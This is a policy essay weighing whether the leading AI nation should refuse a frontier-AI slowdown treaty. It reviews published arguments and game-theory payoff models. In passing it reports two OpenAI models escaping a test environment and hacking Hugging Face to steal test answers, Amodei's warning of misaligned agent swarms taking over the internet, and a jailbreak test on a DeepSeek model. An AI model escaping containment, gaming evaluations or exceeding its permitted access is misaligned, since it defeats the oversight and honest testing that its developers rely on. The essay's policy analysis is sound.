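# The strategic-lead argument against an AI slowdown treaty: does a country that is ahead have reason to refuse?

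## What the argument claims and what kind of treaty it is about

The strategic-lead argument is that a country ahead in AI should refuse to sign a treaty limiting frontier development, because it would lose more than it gained. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A slowdown treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits how fast or how far frontier AI may advance, including an agreement to pause development entirely.

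The argument came up in public in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called on AI companies and then governments to slow the rate at which models improve. Garekar counted leaders from OpenAI and Google among the supporters in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). President Donald Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

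A reporter had asked Trump about slowing down or regulating the industry, not about a treaty. A country that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not. A treaty would bind China too, so wanting to stay ahead is not by itself a reason to refuse one. The case for refusal also needs premises about how the treaty would change the gap and whether the other side would comply.

### Why the question centres on two states

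The leader is the country with the most capable AI, currently the United States, and the follower is the country with the next most capable, currently China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes companies in the two countries as far ahead of all others in frontier models. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and little sign that the two countries will reach an arms-control agreement.

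*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. It gives rough estimates of how long others would take to catch up under different kinds of pause. If the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other countries therefore matter eventually, but no treaty can work without these two, and their combined influence would probably bring most others in.

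Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic calls it "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) named access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, as the main controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has its own stake in the contest, but the point still matters for treaty design. Compute is physical, so inspectors can count it, and a treaty that limits it would limit the resource in which the leader may be furthest ahead.

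### The five premises

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* makes the observation that the case for racing looks straightforward but conceals several premises, each of which deserves its own analysis. The same holds for the case against a treaty, which has five:

1. The leader has a lead.
2. The lead is worth having.
3. A treaty would shrink the lead or stop it from growing.
4. The follower would cheat, or would gain more from the treaty than the leader.
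5. The leader can get whatever safety it needs without a treaty.

All five appear in a short article by McBride and Thierer (2025), *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They write that the United States is the clear leader, that technological dominance is a key component of its national security, and that other nations would use any American limits to catch up or race ahead. They add that states cheat when their security is at stake, and that global AI safety depends on continued American leadership.

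A lead supports the argument only if the country is ahead in whatever the treaty limits and will still be ahead when the treaty takes effect. Trump has said that the United States leads "by a lot", while experts consulted for *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) put the lead at a few months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes about seven months. Those figures are for models, and a country can be a few months ahead in models but much further ahead in chips, or ahead in both but behind in using AI.

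That last possibility bears on whether the lead is worth having. A government has reason to protect a lead in models only if the lead turns into wealth, military strength or bargaining power. In the most ambitious version of the argument, it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to let one actor dominate the whole world. If such a threshold exists and the leader would cross it first, even a few months' lead could justify almost any sacrifice. McBride and Thierer rely on a more ordinary benefit, the power and influence that go to countries in control of AI and its supply chains. On that version, a few months' lead has a finite value that a government could weigh against other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that would undercut both versions.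 China would accept models a year or two behind and build them into robots, drones and missile targeting, while the better American models sat in data centres answering questions.

Whether a treaty would shrink the lead depends on its terms and on how the lead would change without it. The leader should compare the gap under the treaty with the gap it would otherwise have had, which may be quite different from today's. A treaty that preserves today's gap holds the leader back if it is pulling away, but protects its lead if the follower is catching up.

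The premise about the follower combines two claims. The first concerns breakout, in which one party secretly advances while the other keeps to the agreement. Breakout hurts the leader only if the follower can hide it for long enough to matter. Without a treaty, the follower would advance openly at full speed, so the added danger comes from the leader having stopped. A follower working in secret would probably also work more slowly. At a third of its normal pace, it would need 21 months to make up seven months of progress. The second claim concerns relative gains, or what a state gains compared with its rival, and it can hold even if nobody cheats. A treaty may make both countries safer but benefit the follower more, because the follower would no longer be behind. Inspections could add to this imbalance if the leader has more secrets to lose, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive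 information among the drawbacks of their draft.

Some people think the leader can manage its safety alone, either by winning or by choosing to slow down. Trump said that winning would help to deal with the risks. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied to the company heads that they were free to slow down on their own. Both approaches work only if the danger comes mainly from the leader's own models, where domestic rules and company decisions can address it, or if the leader can defend itself against whatever the follower builds. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But a leader seven months ahead would lose its lead if it took that long and the follower did not slow down too.

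Three of the five premises together establish that the leader would lose something by signing: the lead exists, it is valuable, and a treaty would reduce it. The premise that the follower cannot be trusted adds to that loss and lowers what the leader can expect in return, and the claim about safety removes most of the remaining benefit. A government could accept that a treaty would reduce its lead and still sign, if it thought that the follower would comply and that the danger was too large to handle alone.

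### Four kinds of limit

"Slowing down" can mean several things, which affect the gap between the two sides differently. A freeze stops each side at its current level. A common ceiling sets the same upper limit for everyone. A limit on the rate of progress lets both sides continue at no more than an agreed speed. A ban on one capability leaves other AI development unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for three of these. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited both countries' underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A protocol on blinding lasers bans those weapons but not other military lasers. Amodei's essay includes a rate limit for AI among its options. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Amodei considers a ban on narrow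 and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest agreement to reach. He thinks shared testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops its own successors would be the hardest.

A small invented example shows what happens to a seven-month gap. Let one point stand for a month of progress at today's pace. The leader is at 100 and the follower at 93, and without a treaty each gains a point a month. Two years later they stand as follows:

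| Limit | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 124 | 117 | 7 |
| Freeze | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Common ceiling at 106 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| Rate limit of half a point a month | 112 | 105 | 7 |
| Ban on one capability | 124 | 117 | 7, outside the banned field |

Under the common ceiling, the leader reaches 106 after six months and must stop there until the follower catches up in month 13. A ceiling at the leader's present level would close the gap in seven months, and a higher one would take longer, but any ceiling that both sides can reach eventually leaves them level. Under the freeze, the leader keeps its seven-point lead for as long as the freeze lasts.

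The example leaves out diffusion, the progress that a follower makes by copying or learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a generic leader and follower in which diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month. It therefore distinguishes the raw lead, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. With the ceiling at 100, the follower then draws level in a little over five months. A freeze that stopped the follower's own research but not the copying would leave only about half a point of the gap after two years, so a freeze keeps the lead only if it also covers theft and imitation.

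Rate limits look better for the leader. The gap stays at seven points, and since both sides now move at half speed, the follower needs 14 months to reach the leader's present position. Amodei argues that slowing from an extreme pace to a merely fast one "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". The table supports this as long as both sides were advancing equally fast before the limit. If the follower would have advanced only 0.8 points a month, the gap would have grown to almost 12 points in two years without a treaty, whereas a shared limit of half a point a month holds it at seven.

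What a treaty counts also matters. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build. If the leader had 40 gigawatts and the follower 10, and each could add 10, the leader would still be 30 gigawatts ahead, but it would go from having four times the follower's capacity to two and a half times, which a leader that cares about the ratio would consider a loss.

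A ban on one capability is the kind of treaty that would set the leader back least, provided that the capability is a side branch such as weapons design. A ban on AI that builds better AI would restrict the source of the leader's future progress, so it would act much like a limit on the rate of progress.

### A full treaty text

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines these types. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the plan in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission.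 Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Each party must therefore keep any larger cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

The treaty sets the same training ceiling for every country, and that ceiling is below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 already exceeded it, taking about 3×10²⁴ operations to train. Countries may keep running their existing models, but further training of those models is capped at 10²³ operations. The follower could not legally train a new model on the scale of the leader's best existing ones, so for models of that size the ceiling works more like a freeze. The leader could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train better models, though it could still run more copies of the old ones.

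A cap on compute alone would not preserve even that position for long. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, so after two years a permitted run would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. They therefore add a ban on research that advances frontier AI, though compliance with it is much harder to verify than the location of chips. Finke would instead expect the parties to raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions, so it would work more like a rate limit than a fixed ceiling.

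The United States would have no more say than China under the treaty. The two countries start as the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and either can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Inspections of suspected secret sites also require consensus, so each country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and whistleblowers. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, which makes it harder for a country that is ahead to sign now and withdraw later.

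Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this loss because they reject the premise that the leader can make itself safe alone. They think superintelligence built anywhere under present conditions would threaten everyone. They therefore disagree with McBride and Thierer mostly about the danger, and much less about how a treaty would affect the lead. The five premises rest on different kinds of evidence, and the following sections test them one by one.

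## The published case for refusing, and the published replies

Almost everyone who has written about an AI treaty accepts that the United States is ahead. They disagree about how valuable the lead is and whether China would keep an agreement, but they disagree most about how dangerous frontier AI is. Writers who think the danger is modest tend to reject binding limits outright, while those who expect AI to escape human control usually want China's cooperation in some form.

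### The case against any binding limit

In a January 2025 article, McBride and Thierer accept all five premises. They expect AI to improve defence, medicine, science and public administration, and they say it already helps the United States with cyber defence and autonomous military systems. They also reject the main reason for wanting a treaty, citing recent research to argue that fears for democracy are overblown and that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If they are right, the leading country has little to gain from any country's restraint.

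McBride and Thierer also raise practical objections. People within a single country disagree about what an "aligned" model is, so governments with opposed political systems could hardly agree, and China had recently declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, expensive or hard to move. To monitor AI, they would probably need access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which companies had already refused to give the first AI safety institutes, the government bodies set up to test models. McBride and Thierer also cite the general risk of cheating and argue that such agreements will never bind illiberal governments. They object to formally binding constraints but not to dialogue.

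The objections about alignment and access apply mainly to a treaty that regulates how models behave. A treaty that caps training computation and counts chips does not require the parties to agree on what "aligned" means, and inspectors would need to see less of the code. Companies have also become more open to outside access since 2025. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and it has since begun working with them. Admitting Chinese inspectors would go much further, so the access objection still largely applies to international verification.

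Others share McBride and Thierer's distrust of China without rejecting talks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia says that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but has little willingness to make robust commitments and keep them. The author still thinks Trump and Xi Jinping should discuss AI.

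### Extending the lead before negotiating

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) treats a bigger lead as a step towards cooperation. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones). American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States has not acted, and Chinese models are level or only a few months behind.

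Anthropic says the prospects for useful safety talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage. One reason it gives is that a close race makes companies release models without enough testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. The company also considers Chinese developers less careful. It reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In an American government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

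These points explain why a close race is bad for safety, but they do not show that a leader with a two-year advantage would want to sign a treaty. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to produce better algorithms and then a durable lead in AI. Each year, a leader in that position would gain bargaining power, but it would also give up more by signing and so have less reason to bargain.

The larger lead would be in place in 2028, and Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by then. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the leader may need an agreement before it has the lead that is supposed to make one possible.

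Anthropic stands to gain commercially from both of the policies it recommends, though this doesn't make its reasoning wrong. Tighter chip controls and rules against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and promoting exports of American AI would help its sales. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was still pressing for such controls in July, two weeks before its chief executive signed a letter about slowing AI down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit on every developer's speed would tend to preserve the leading company's position, much as it would the leading country's.

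### Slowing down while staying ahead

The letter that Amodei signed, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the other signatories. The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

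The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier of automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with help from a third party, rather than a pause. A government could support that effort without giving up any of its lead, and the tools might resolve some of McBride and Thierer's doubts about verification.

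Amodei's September essay went further and called for companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a swarm as badly misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. His plan starts with evaluators working inside each company to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

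Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give safety work more time without sacrificing the American lead. He therefore accepts that the lead exists and is valuable, but denies that every limit must shrink it. A limit can leave the lead intact only if China slows down too. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei recognises this and thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. That lead is well short of the extra year or two he wants, so the rest would have to come from Chinese restraint or a longer lead.

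In November, Amodei (2026) described the international part of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He argued that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making superintelligent AI very safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He therefore rejects the idea that the leader can get the safety it needs without an agreement. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about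 two months.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Opponents of a treaty could reply that the leader would be giving up its lead before it got anything in return. If a seven-month lead disappeared during a year of talks, the United States would no longer be ahead when it resumed. Lifland would try to prevent that by slowing China in other ways if the talks broke down, but the plan still depends on Washington recognising early enough that talks have failed.

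### Whether the leader could slow down alone

The mid-2026 newsletter essay *America First* considers whether the United States needs China's agreement at all. It notes a tension between two claims often made in the industry: that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and that Chinese companies progress mostly by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slower American progress would slow China too, and no treaty would be necessary. Companies could also give others less to copy by delaying the release of new capabilities, without slowing their internal work by as much.

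The essay's evidence is thin. It consists largely of social media posts, including an independent researcher's rough estimate of what explains the abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The essay acknowledges that Chinese companies have invented techniques that American ones now use, and it describes its idea as speculation. It calls for measuring how much of each non-American model's ability comes from the public capabilities of American models.

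That number would matter a great deal. Suppose that the follower is seven months behind and currently keeps pace with the leader, and that the progress it makes by copying is proportional to the gap. If none of its progress comes from copying, it catches up seven months after the leader stops. If half does, it takes nearly ten months, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes, and if nine-tenths does, it takes about a year and a half. The leader could stop indefinitely without being overtaken only if the follower did no useful research of its own. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the follower's reliance on copying would have to be very high to give Amodei the time he wants. They also depend on Chinese companies not putting more effort into original research once new American models stopped appearing.

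Someone opposed to any slowdown could agree with the essay that Chinese companies rely on American models, but conclude that the United States could cut off their access and keep going at full speed. Anthropic proposed something close to this in May. The case for a unilateral slowdown therefore also depends on the claim that American models are themselves dangerous enough to justify the delay.

### Bargaining from ahead

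Goldstein and Salib (2026) say in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling, or holding back China's progress, to get a deal that binds both sides. Like Lifland, they think the leader needs an agreement, but they would use its advantage to obtain one.

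Two sources suggest that they are right about China's attitude. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in which a counterpart in Beijing was told that the Americans and Soviets had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." In September the state-run Global Times published Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts described calls to slow down and refusals to do so as two ways of containing China. These are one conversation and one newspaper article, not official positions. But if they reflect official thinking, China would be reluctant to sign the freeze, which protects the American lead better than a common ceiling does.

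Goldstein and Salib had set out some of this reasoning a year and a half earlier in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, should probably run. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because neither can be confident of surviving it. Similarly, the closer the United States and China are, the more each has to gain from a truce.

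The analogy supports refusal in one case, since a country far enough ahead is right to keep running. Goldstein and Salib also discuss races with momentum, in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. A leader in such a race has reason to try harder as its lead grows. When the two sides are almost level, extra effort gains little, and the rival can match it. A lead of a few months is between these cases. Whether it resembles the half-mile finish depends on how far away the decisive capability is and whether the lead is growing.

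In 2025 they proposed a joint American and Chinese laboratory, with equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue, so that both countries would obtain the most powerful systems at the same time. That would give up the lead altogether, whereas the later proposal treats American strength as something to trade.

The best reply is that a leader able to throttle its rival should keep doing so. If throttling works, the United States can stay ahead without a treaty, and if it doesn't, China has no reason to make concessions to end it. This reply is strong if the lead itself keeps the country safe, but weaker if the danger is uncontrolled AI, because throttling does nothing about the risk from American models and may only delay a dangerous Chinese one. A leader worried about that risk might well prefer verified restraint to a few more months' advantage.

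This also seems to be where Goldstein and Salib disagree with Amodei. He wants to keep export controls on chips, the most obvious way to slow China's progress, while the two countries coordinate. China would then be agreeing to slow down while the United States continued to hold it back, which looks very much like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

### Whether winning is worth the danger

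Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address the most ambitious version of the strategic-lead argument, in which the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. They do not dispute this assumption, but argue that it requires AI to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up and to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. They conclude that these conditions, which make the advantage so valuable, also make it extremely dangerous to pursue.

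Under those conditions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to work in secret, but the data centres would probably be too large to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare time for safety. Espionage would let China keep up, and preventing it would give China more reason to use force.

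Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to overpower the world's armies would be a catastrophe for its creators if they lost control of it, and that sudden improvement would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even a system that stayed under control could destroy American democracy, because the company or agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country. They conclude that both states would be better off with mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other to. Even verification that was far from perfect could give them enough confidence to hold back.

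One of their own examples shows how a government could accept most of this and still refuse. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster through loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous. It will then choose to build. Restraint would be the safer choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10%. That standard is less demanding than certainty, but a government that believed McBride and Thierer about cheating would think no treaty could meet it.

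A more cautious advocate of refusal could appeal to the ordinary benefits of leadership. Katzke and Futerman's position allows for this, since they think a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. Their argument therefore supports a treaty on superintelligence much more than it supports a general slowdown.

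*The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing harms. It responds to the American Enterprise Institute's claim that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The essay argues that an ordinary weapon mostly harms the enemy, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer too. If that harm is large and likely enough, racing has a negative expected value, and a selfish state would do better under a moratorium. The essay contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb, whose builders understood the mechanism well enough to predict that it would devastate the target and not themselves.

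The KU Leuven group notes that current investment suggests states have not reached this point, and that problems with trust and verification could still prevent a deal. It also says that people increasingly recognise the cost, but its evidence for this is uneven, because the two American opinion polls it cites are both from 2023 and cannot show a trend.

Those who favour refusing can also argue that if an AI accident anywhere would harm everyone, the United States has reason to want the most careful developer to build powerful AI first. Amodei makes this argument in a passage that Bauschard quotes, writing that Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". But building it first does not stop a less careful country from building the same thing a year later. The leader would also need defences that could cope with the follower's AI, or enough power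 to prevent the follower from building it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes a related objection to Amodei's plan, that a catastrophic loss of control would affect coalition members and everyone else alike.

### Whether a lead becomes lasting dominance

Anthropic gives the fullest account of how a lead could last. More compute lets companies run more experiments and find better algorithms. Better models then help build their successors, so an early advantage grows. The company also expects military benefits to follow quickly, since a government could start using a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American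 infrastructure. Anthropic still dislikes the word "race", because it sees a contest with no finish line.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, agree that there is no finish line but conclude that being ahead brings only small and temporary rewards. They think AI knowledge leaks too easily for a lead to last. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They argue that to win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or force it to submit by threatening to annihilate it.

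Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead in AI has some value, but they say a government should weigh it against the drawbacks of pursuing it, as with a lead in any other competitive industry. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. Part of the American advantage in AI is of this kind because it depends on chips. Arbel and Tokson may therefore be right about algorithms while Anthropic is right about compute.

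Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. In May 2026 they accepted that a lead could last if AI improved itself at a compounding rate, but they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. By September, Amodei reported that AI's contribution to its own development had drastically accelerated progress. Their exception now deserves more weight than they gave it, although the follower's systems may soon speed up its progress too, so the leader may not pull away for good. Their examples of copying also come mostly from released models or published research. Some models are never meant for release, such as an internal OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face incident. Competitors need access to a model to distil it, so the capabilities of unreleased models would spread more slowly unless spies stole them.

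Even a lasting lead in models would not automatically become military power. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but disputes Amodei's claim that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Drones also require factories, minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains. To matter militarily, a lead must produce a specific difference in capability that is large enough to overcome the other side's defences and that lasts beyond the next model release. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services.

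How quickly advances leak, and how quickly they become military power, affect both how much the leader should value its lead and how much it should fear cheating. If advances leak within months and take years to become military power, a leader gives up little by signing, and a cheat gains little by breaking out. If small advantages compound into dominance, the lead is worth far more, but a few months of undetected Chinese work under a treaty would also matter far more. Those who refuse because a lead could be decisive therefore have good reason to worry about breakout. They also have to accept Katzke and Futerman's point that China would see an American lead in the same way. Bauschard accepts this when he warns that such a lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window".

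## When a leader gains by refusing: models from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Applied to an AI treaty, it shows which beliefs about the danger, the lead and the rival would make refusing the leader's better choice, but those beliefs have to come from outside the theory.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

People who think a treaty is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. In the AI version, defecting means building and cooperating means pausing. Each country would build to win if its rival paused and to avoid losing if its rival built, so an agreement would collapse even though both prefer it to a race.

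In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. Each hunter does best to stay if he expects the other to stay, and to go after a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Both players prefer mutual cooperation. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence.

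*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives how likely a loss of control must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that winning with a system under control is worth W, losing to such a system is worth −W, and a loss of control is worth −D to both countries. If neither builds, both get zero. A country that builds while its rival pauses wins if it keeps control and suffers the disaster if it does not, so it does better to pause when the chance of losing control is higher than W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

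The table gives one country's expected payoffs when the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and the two countries are equally likely to win a race.

| Chance of losing control | Both pause | It builds alone | Both build | Its rival builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 12% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

At 5%, the country builds whether or not its rival pauses, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 12% and 20%, it would rather pause if its rival does, which makes the game a stag hunt.

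Even in a stag hunt, the country has to trust its rival. If it puts the risk from AI at 12%, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause too. At 20%, a 44% likelihood is enough. A government that fears AI more can therefore accept weaker verification. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers arms control between close rivals extremely unstable because breakout would be too easy and too tempting. If he is right, a leader might never be confident enough to sign if it puts the risk at 12%, but might still sign if it puts the risk at 20%.

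The post mentions in a footnote that when the risk is low, the side favoured to win can be in a game called Deadlock, in which it prefers a race to a mutual pause. With the payoffs above and a 90% chance of winning, the leader is in Deadlock whenever the risk is below about 8%. It should then refuse even a treaty that its rival would certainly keep. This is the simplest form of the strategic-lead argument, and it depends on the leader thinking the danger is small, as McBride and Thierer do.

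The post assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from doing harm. If the loser's system could also cause a disaster, both countries would have more reason to pause.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon derive a similar condition. Two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and both countries lose c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first, so the accelerating country raises its own chance from one half to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If it exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable.

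For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and x is 20%, accelerating gains a country 2.4. A shared loss above 2.4 would make restraint stable. A more valuable second place would also make it stable, because a country that expects to benefit from its rival's AI has less reason to race. In Abraham and colleagues' model with repeated choices, restraint is also easier to sustain if the breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime.

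### A worked example of refusal

Neither of these models covers the choice a leader would face. A real treaty would leave some danger, and it could either preserve the lead or remove it. The illustration below uses invented numbers and includes both possibilities.

Suppose survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the world that AI creates is worth another 4, which the two can share. A race has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and a treaty reduces that chance to 10%. The leader has a 90% chance of winning a race, so by racing it expects 0.6 × (1 + 3.6) = 2.76. A treaty that splits control equally gives it slightly less, 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.70, so it refuses. If the treaty is instead a freeze that gives the leader a 90% share of control, it expects 0.9 × (1 + 3.6) = 4.14 and accepts.

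| Leader's chance of winning | Race | Treaty with an equal split | Freeze that keeps its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.76 | 2.70 | 4.14 |
| 70% | 2.28 | 2.70 | 3.42 |

A leader with a 70% chance of winning also accepts the equal split. Refusing therefore benefits a government only if it has a large lead and the treaty would take that lead away.

The break-even risk is the chance of catastrophe in a race at which racing and the equal split are worth the same. For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 4.6 if there is no catastrophe, so the break-even point is where (1 − risk) × 4.6 = 2.70, a risk of about 41%. The leader should refuse the equal split if it thinks the risk from racing is lower than that. With a 70% chance of winning, the break-even risk falls to 29%. With a 50% chance, it is 10%, the same as the risk under the treaty, so the leader should sign if the treaty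 reduces the risk at all.

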